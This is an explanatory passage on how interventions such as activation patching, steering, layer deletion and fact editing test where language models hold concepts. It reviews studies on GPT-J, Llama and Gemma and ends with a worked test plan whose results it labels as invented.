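A researcher can test a chosen layer by altering its states, running the later layers as usual, and checking how the output changes. If the model stops using the concept or uses a different one, the altered states mattered. Researchers alter states in several ways, and these methods test different things.

### What each intervention can show

Suppose a model completes a prompt about France with "Paris" and a matching prompt about Japan with "Tokyo". In activation patching, a researcher copies one state from the Japan run into the France run. If the answer becomes "Tokyo", the copied state is enough to redirect the model, given everything else in the run. If the answer changes to something else, the model needed the original state to produce "Paris", but the new state wasn't enough to produce "Tokyo".

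Direction removal tests whether the model needs a state's component along one direction. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the state, $h' = h + \alpha u$, and tests whether that is enough to produce a behaviour. Steering can't show that the model normally produces the behaviour that way.

Layer deletion sets a layer's addition $F_l$ to zero, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$ and everything earlier layers wrote stays in the residual stream. It therefore tests whether the model needs what the layer adds, whereas a bottleneck claim is about the states passed between layers. If layer 2 writes a concept along one direction and layer 3 doesn't change it, deleting layer 3 has no effect on the concept, even though the concept may have no other route through that layer.

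### Tracing a fact and editing it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used patching to look for where a model recalls a fact. Its method, causal tracing, runs a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", then runs it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores states from the clean run, one location at a time, and records how much of the probability returns. Tracing usually restores several adjacent layers at once (ten in this example), so it locates a fact only to within a few layers.

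Restoring states at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect over a range of layers. When Meng and colleagues froze the feed-forward outputs at their noised values, restoring early-layer states no longer had an effect, but restoring later ones still did. This suggests that feed-forward blocks at the end of the name retrieve the fact, and that later states already contain it. Not every fact fitted this pattern; for "Madame de Montesson", the decisive token was "Madame".

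*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found a similar structure in GPT-J, a 28-layer model. It also found that attention at the last token of the name had a strong effect in the earliest layers, probably because the model was assembling the name from its tokens. An early effect of this kind shows where the model identifies the subject of the text, which happens before it retrieves anything about that subject.

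Researchers also used tracing to choose where to edit facts. ROME changes a fact by altering the weights of a single feed-forward block, and its default in GPT-J is layer 6, based on average tracing results. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 individual facts that GPT-J knew. If facts are stored where tracing finds them, edits at layer 6 should work best for the facts with the strongest tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6 and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

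These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average score exceeded 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the researchers tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

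Their explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what other layers contribute. Tracing locates the layers whose states carry a fact, but an edit can work at many layers that never held it. So a successful edit at an early layer doesn't confirm that the concept was there. More recent studies mostly alter states while the model runs instead of changing its weights, and they have found the same mismatch between where a fact is held and where an intervention works.

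### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) either deleted one layer or swapped two adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then compared the outputs with those of the intact models on a million tokens of text. The altered models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of the original prediction accuracy without retraining, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

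The first layer was the main exception. Deleting or swapping it was catastrophic, and the model then spread its predictions thinly over many words. Belrose and colleagues had similarly found that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other barely raised the model's uncertainty. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was also catastrophic.

Deleting the first layer leaves every token's embedding in the stream, so the information in the text is still there, but the second layer no longer gets input in the form it learned to handle. Lad and colleagues suggest that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. In Pythia, attention and the feed-forward block run in parallel, so the first feed-forward block can respond only to the current token. Losing the first layer would damage the use of any concept, so a deletion test there would appear to support whatever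 concept the researcher had in mind, and the layer could easily be mistaken for a bottleneck.

In *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024), deleting a shallow layer from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B lowered scores on two multiple-choice knowledge tests more than deleting a deep one did, and the paper chose the first half of the layers as the core area for adding knowledge. But the altered models also scored zero on mathematics and programming tests, so the lower knowledge scores can't show that shallow layers hold knowledge in particular.

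Lad and colleagues use the deletions and several other measurements to propose that models work in four stages with blurred boundaries. The first is detokenization, in which attention to nearby tokens joins word fragments and names. During the second, feature engineering, probes improve and patching has large effects, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next word. The third, prediction ensembling, starts around the middle of the stack, where neurons that raise the scores of particular words become common. These neurons are most common at about 85 percent of the model's depth. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that lower scores outnumber those that raise them.

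If this account is right, the layer where a concept first appears in the logit lens will usually fall in the third stage, after the model has built the concept. But most of the evidence for the stages is correlational and comes from averages over many kinds of token, so individual concepts may follow different schedules.

### Steering where the lens shows nothing

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) expected steering to fail wherever the answer couldn't be read with the logit lens. He tested twelve tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, on base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. For each task, he averaged the last-token states of 15 prompts with worked examples and of 15 prompts without any. The difference between the two averages is a function vector, which he added to the last token's state in prompts without examples.

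He counted steering as successful if accuracy exceeded 10 percent, and the lens as successful if the correct token was among its top ten for more than 10 percent of prompts at some layer. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, steering worked but the lens failed. In only three, the lens worked but steering failed, and two of those involved a task that needed a different scoring method. In the most striking case, adding the vector at layer 4 of the base Llama model raised accuracy on capitals to 0.880, while the lens's best score was 0.056, at layer 32.

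More flexible decoders recovered some of the missing answers. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 gaps, and a small neural network trained to read the answer from the states closed five of ten (the paper counts 14 cases in one table and ten in another). Nadaf also trained a control version of each network on shuffled answers. The control was essential for the colours of objects. The networks trained on correct answers put the right colour in their top ten more than 80 percent of the time, but the controls did at least as well because there are so few common colours to guess from.

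Two features of the design weaken the comparison between lens and steering. First, the lens readings come from runs without the vector. At the end of the stack, the lens should reproduce the model's output, so an accuracy of 0.056 at layer 32 suggests that the unsteered model wasn't about to name the capital, and the earlier layers may have had no answer to show. Second, a steered answer counts if it appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens is scored only on the next token. This could explain why lens accuracy in the same task still peaked at 0.078 with the vector added, even though most of the steered completions contained the capital.

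The vectors themselves are better evidence. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to them, the top tokens were mostly fragments such as "aber" and "oman", even for tasks where steering was more than 90 percent accurate. The vectors also tended to work best in early layers, averaging layer 6.5 for capitals in the base Llama model, although another passage in the paper gives later ranges. He concludes that a function vector encodes an instruction, such as "name the capital", that later layers carry out. This conclusion fits the results and doesn't depend on the disputed scoring.

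### Lens accuracy as a guide to the layer

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reached an apparently opposite result. He used the logit lens to choose where to steer, measuring how often the lens at each layer ranked the correct word first in the whole vocabulary. To steer toward an answer such as "Spanish", he took the average state of prompts with that answer, subtracted the average state of prompts with other answers, and added the difference to the states of those other prompts. He measured the steering effect as the rise in the probability of "Spanish".

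In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, lens accuracy was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five groups of prompts and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect followed the same pattern, and its rank correlation with lens accuracy across layers was 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the group. Some correlation was inevitable because both rise with depth, but a partial correlation of 0.51 remained after controlling for layer number.

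For four of the five groups, steering at the layer where the logit lens was most accurate gave at least 99.7 percent of the best possible effect. The exception was geography, where the logit lens was most accurate at layer 25 but steering there had only a thousandth of the effect it had at layer 22. The tuned lens identified the right layer for geography but did worse on the other four groups. For arithmetic, steering at the layer identified with the tuned lens slightly lowered the target's probability. A lens that recovers more of what a state contains is therefore not necessarily a better guide to where to steer.

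Billa also asked which concepts could be steered at all. Across 24 groups of prompts with two possible answers each, a group's peak lens accuracy correlated with its largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Part of this correlation comes from groups where both numbers are near zero. Leaving those groups out lowered it to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but it stayed above 0.8 in the three Qwen and Llama models.

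A linear probe classified the answers with more than 93 percent accuracy at every layer, including the first, yet steering in the early layers had no effect. A researcher who relied on an early peak in a separability curve would therefore have chosen a layer where adding the difference between the classes does nothing.

### How both results can hold

Billa adds to the state a direction that represents an answer, and it has to raise the score of one word. Nadaf adds a direction that represents a task, and it works by changing what later layers compute. An answer direction estimated from the model's states is effective once those states point towards the answer's row in the unembedding, which is also when the answer can be decoded from them with the logit lens. A task direction tends to work at earlier layers, because the layers after it have to carry out the task.

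Steering can work at a layer where the lens shows no effect. In the earlier twelve-layer example, the third entry of the state records whether a text is about France. Adding 10 to that entry after layer 1 turns the state for another country, (0, 2, −5), into the state for France, (0, 2, 5). The model then outputs "France", but the lens shows no difference until layer 10.

Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) independently support this reading in *MicroLens*, which describes a viewer for decoding any state with the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, changing it and rerunning the layers above. In Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, they added a word's direction to the last token's state, scaled to that state's length. When the direction was the word's row of the unembedding, the word became the top prediction for at least 90 percent of items from layers 6 to 8 onwards, on all four tasks they tried. With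 the Jacobian lens's direction, this did not happen until layers 22 to 30.

An answer direction can therefore work in early layers if the researcher supplies one that already points at the output. Billa's steering failed in early layers because the differences he measured there didn't point at the answer, so the failures don't show that early layers can't be steered. The layer where steering works best is also poor evidence of where a concept forms, because it changes with the choice of direction.

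### Changing a word where the lens finds it

Zahedi and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the words that a lens displays. Their prompts required two steps. For example, to complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. It correctly answered 25 of 46 such questions about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere.

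In the median case, the state was among the Jacobian lens's top five words at the city's own token from layer 7 onwards, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced the component along the "Texas" direction with one along the "California" direction. The table shows the highest success rate at any layer.

| Edit | American cities | Other cities |
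|---|---|---|
| State or country, at the city token, Jacobian-lens direction | 92% | 98% |
| State or country, at the city token, logit-lens direction | 38% | 25% |
| Name of the city, at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| State or country, at the last token | 8% | 22% |

Random edits never produced the new capital. "Texas" was just as readable at the last token, from layer 23, but changing it there mostly failed. On the Dallas question, that edit made the model say "California" instead of the new capital, "Sacramento". A map of lens readings would not have revealed this difference, because it would have shown "Texas" in both places.

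Patching then showed when the information moved from the city token to the last token. Copying the whole activation at the city token from a question about Oakland changed the answer at layers up to 24 and had no effect from layer 25 on. At the last token, the pattern was reversed. The early effect at the city token is partly due to the design, since the two questions differ only there. But the design doesn't determine the layer at which the information moved, which was long after the U.S. state became readable at layer 7.

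For cities outside the United States, changing the country at the city token redirected 98 percent of the answers, so the model was not relying only on a memorized link from city to capital. The readings alone had made that explanation plausible, because the capital usually became readable at the last token as early as the country did, which the paper notes is what such a link would produce.

These results come from one model and cover only single-token words and questions the model answered correctly. The researchers chose the best layer using the same pairs they scored. When they instead chose it on half the pairs and scored the other half, the rates in their simpler lookup tasks changed by at most five points.

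### Uneven results across models

It is unclear how far such findings carry over to other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of the methods, DoLa, uses the logit lens to favour words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the final output, on the theory that factual knowledge builds up gradually with depth.

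On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, DoLa raised the accuracy of the original Llama 7B from 26 to 32 percent and of Pythia from 23 to 26 percent. Accuracy didn't change in five of the other eight models and fell in three, including from 44 to 39 percent in Qwen 2 72B. In several models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers began to rise at the same late layer, so comparing the output with earlier layers didn't help tell them apart.

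The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, use patching. This study builds a function vector from the average outputs of selected attention heads, whereas Nadaf uses a difference between states. A task vector is a whole state taken from a prompt with five worked examples, and it replaces the state in a prompt without any. The researchers counted how often each method recovered at least 90 percent of the model's accuracy with five examples. Function vectors did so in 20 percent of model-task combinations with default settings, and in 52 percent after a search over layers, strengths and numbers of heads. Task vectors did so in 35 percent.

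The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and some models didn't respond to intervention at any layer. A few components carried the task only in some cases. For country capitals in one Mistral model, the vector had no effect until it included 128 attention heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Da Silva and colleagues looked for a cause in the models' architecture and found no clear pattern. A location found by intervening on one model is therefore weak evidence for the same location in another.

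### Misleading failures and successes

An intervention can leave the output unchanged even when the altered state mattered. Suppose an early component adds 4 to the score of "Paris", and a later one adds 4 only if the score is still zero. Deleting either component changes nothing, but deleting both removes the answer. Lad and colleagues cite earlier work on such self-repair, and suggest that residual connections encourage a model to develop many parallel paths. One check is to repeat the edit while holding the later components at their values from the original run, so that they can't compensate.

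An edit may also fail because it used the wrong direction. Zahedi and colleagues swapped words along lens directions in two tasks, opposites and English-to-French translation, and redirected the answer in at most 7 percent of pairs. Copying the entire state from a prompt with the new word succeeded in 80 to 88 percent. The information was therefore at that token, but the lens directions misrepresented it. Without the second experiment, the first would have looked like evidence that the model didn't use the word there.

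A successful intervention is misleading when it puts the model in a state unlike any that real text produces. Suppose that activations on real text range from −5 to 5 along some direction, and that a later neuron raises the score of "France" only when the value exceeds 20. Steering the value to 30 makes the model output "France", although the neuron is inactive on all real text. Nadaf cites earlier work showing that steering can act through such dormant pathways. In his own experiments, he multiplied the vectors by up to five and reported the best accuracy over all strengths and layers, so some of the steered states may have been far outside the normal range.

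Patching reduces this risk because each copied state comes from a real text, but a state about Japan may never normally occur alongside states about France. Smaller edits are generally more trustworthy. In the lookup tasks of Zahedi and colleagues, successful swaps moved the state by only 1 to 5 percent of its length.

### A test plan for an early bottleneck

Suppose a separability curve for a 32-layer model jumps at layer 3, and a researcher claims that information about a text's country must pass through a few directions at that layer. Each text describes a person from one of six countries. In one, a traveller grew up in Lyon and pays in euros, and the text ends with "This traveller's capital city is". A paired text replaces Lyon with Osaka and euros with yen. Two separate words convey the country, so no single token is a bottleneck merely because the texts differ there. The researcher's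 claim is about the model's state at "traveller" in the final phrase, which both texts share.

The researcher uses the first dataset only to specify the claim. At layer 3, the average states for the six countries at "traveller" differ in at most five independent directions, which become the candidate. The researcher also writes down the thresholds for success, then changes nothing afterward.

The second dataset has 200 new pairs with different cities, wording and sentence order, all of which the model answers correctly. For each pair, $D$ is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Tokyo", or the equivalent for other countries. The effect of an edit is

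$$E = \frac{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{edited}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{partner}}}.$$

An effect of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and 1 means the model responded as it does to the partner text. If $D$ is 6 for the original, −6 for the partner and 1.8 after the edit, the effect is 4.2/12, or 0.35. Exchanging every state at layer 3 must give an effect of exactly 1, so this exchange serves as a check on the code. The results in the last column of the table are invented.

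| Edit | If the claim is true | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the five directions at "traveller", layer 3 | above 0.8 | 0.35 |
| Exchange everything else at layer 3 | below 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Exchange the whole state at "traveller", layer 3 | at least as high as the five directions | 0.41 |
| Change five random directions by an equal amount | about 0 | 0.01 |
| Exchange five directions at the city name, layer 3 | about 0 | 0.30 |
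| Exchange five directions at "traveller", layer 2 | well below the effect at layer 3 | 0.29 |
| Exchange five directions at "traveller", layer 4 | similar to layer 3, unless later tokens have already taken the information | 0.37 |

For the other layers and positions, the researcher estimates five new directions from the first dataset. If the researcher reused those from "traveller" at layer 3, a change of direction could be mistaken for a loss of effect. Layer 2 is a more informative comparison than layer 4, because the residual stream normally carries layer 3's output into layer 4. Henry's ablations showed that random directions are an easy control to beat. The researcher could add a harder control by making changes of the same size along directions that separate texts by an unrelated property, such as past and present tense.

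With 200 pairs and a standard deviation of 0.3 across them, the 95 percent margin of error is about 0.04. The claim fails if the effect of the five directions is clearly below 0.8 or the effect of everything else is clearly above 0.2. It also fails if both exchanges have small effects, because each part would then be compensating for changes to the other.

The invented results refute the claim. The five directions matter, because exchanging them moves the answer about a third of the way and random changes have no effect. But exchanging everything else moves the answer further, so most of the information about the country is carried outside those directions. A study that compared the five directions only with random changes could have missed this and reported a bottleneck. The small step between layers 2 and 3 also gives no reason to single out layer 3.
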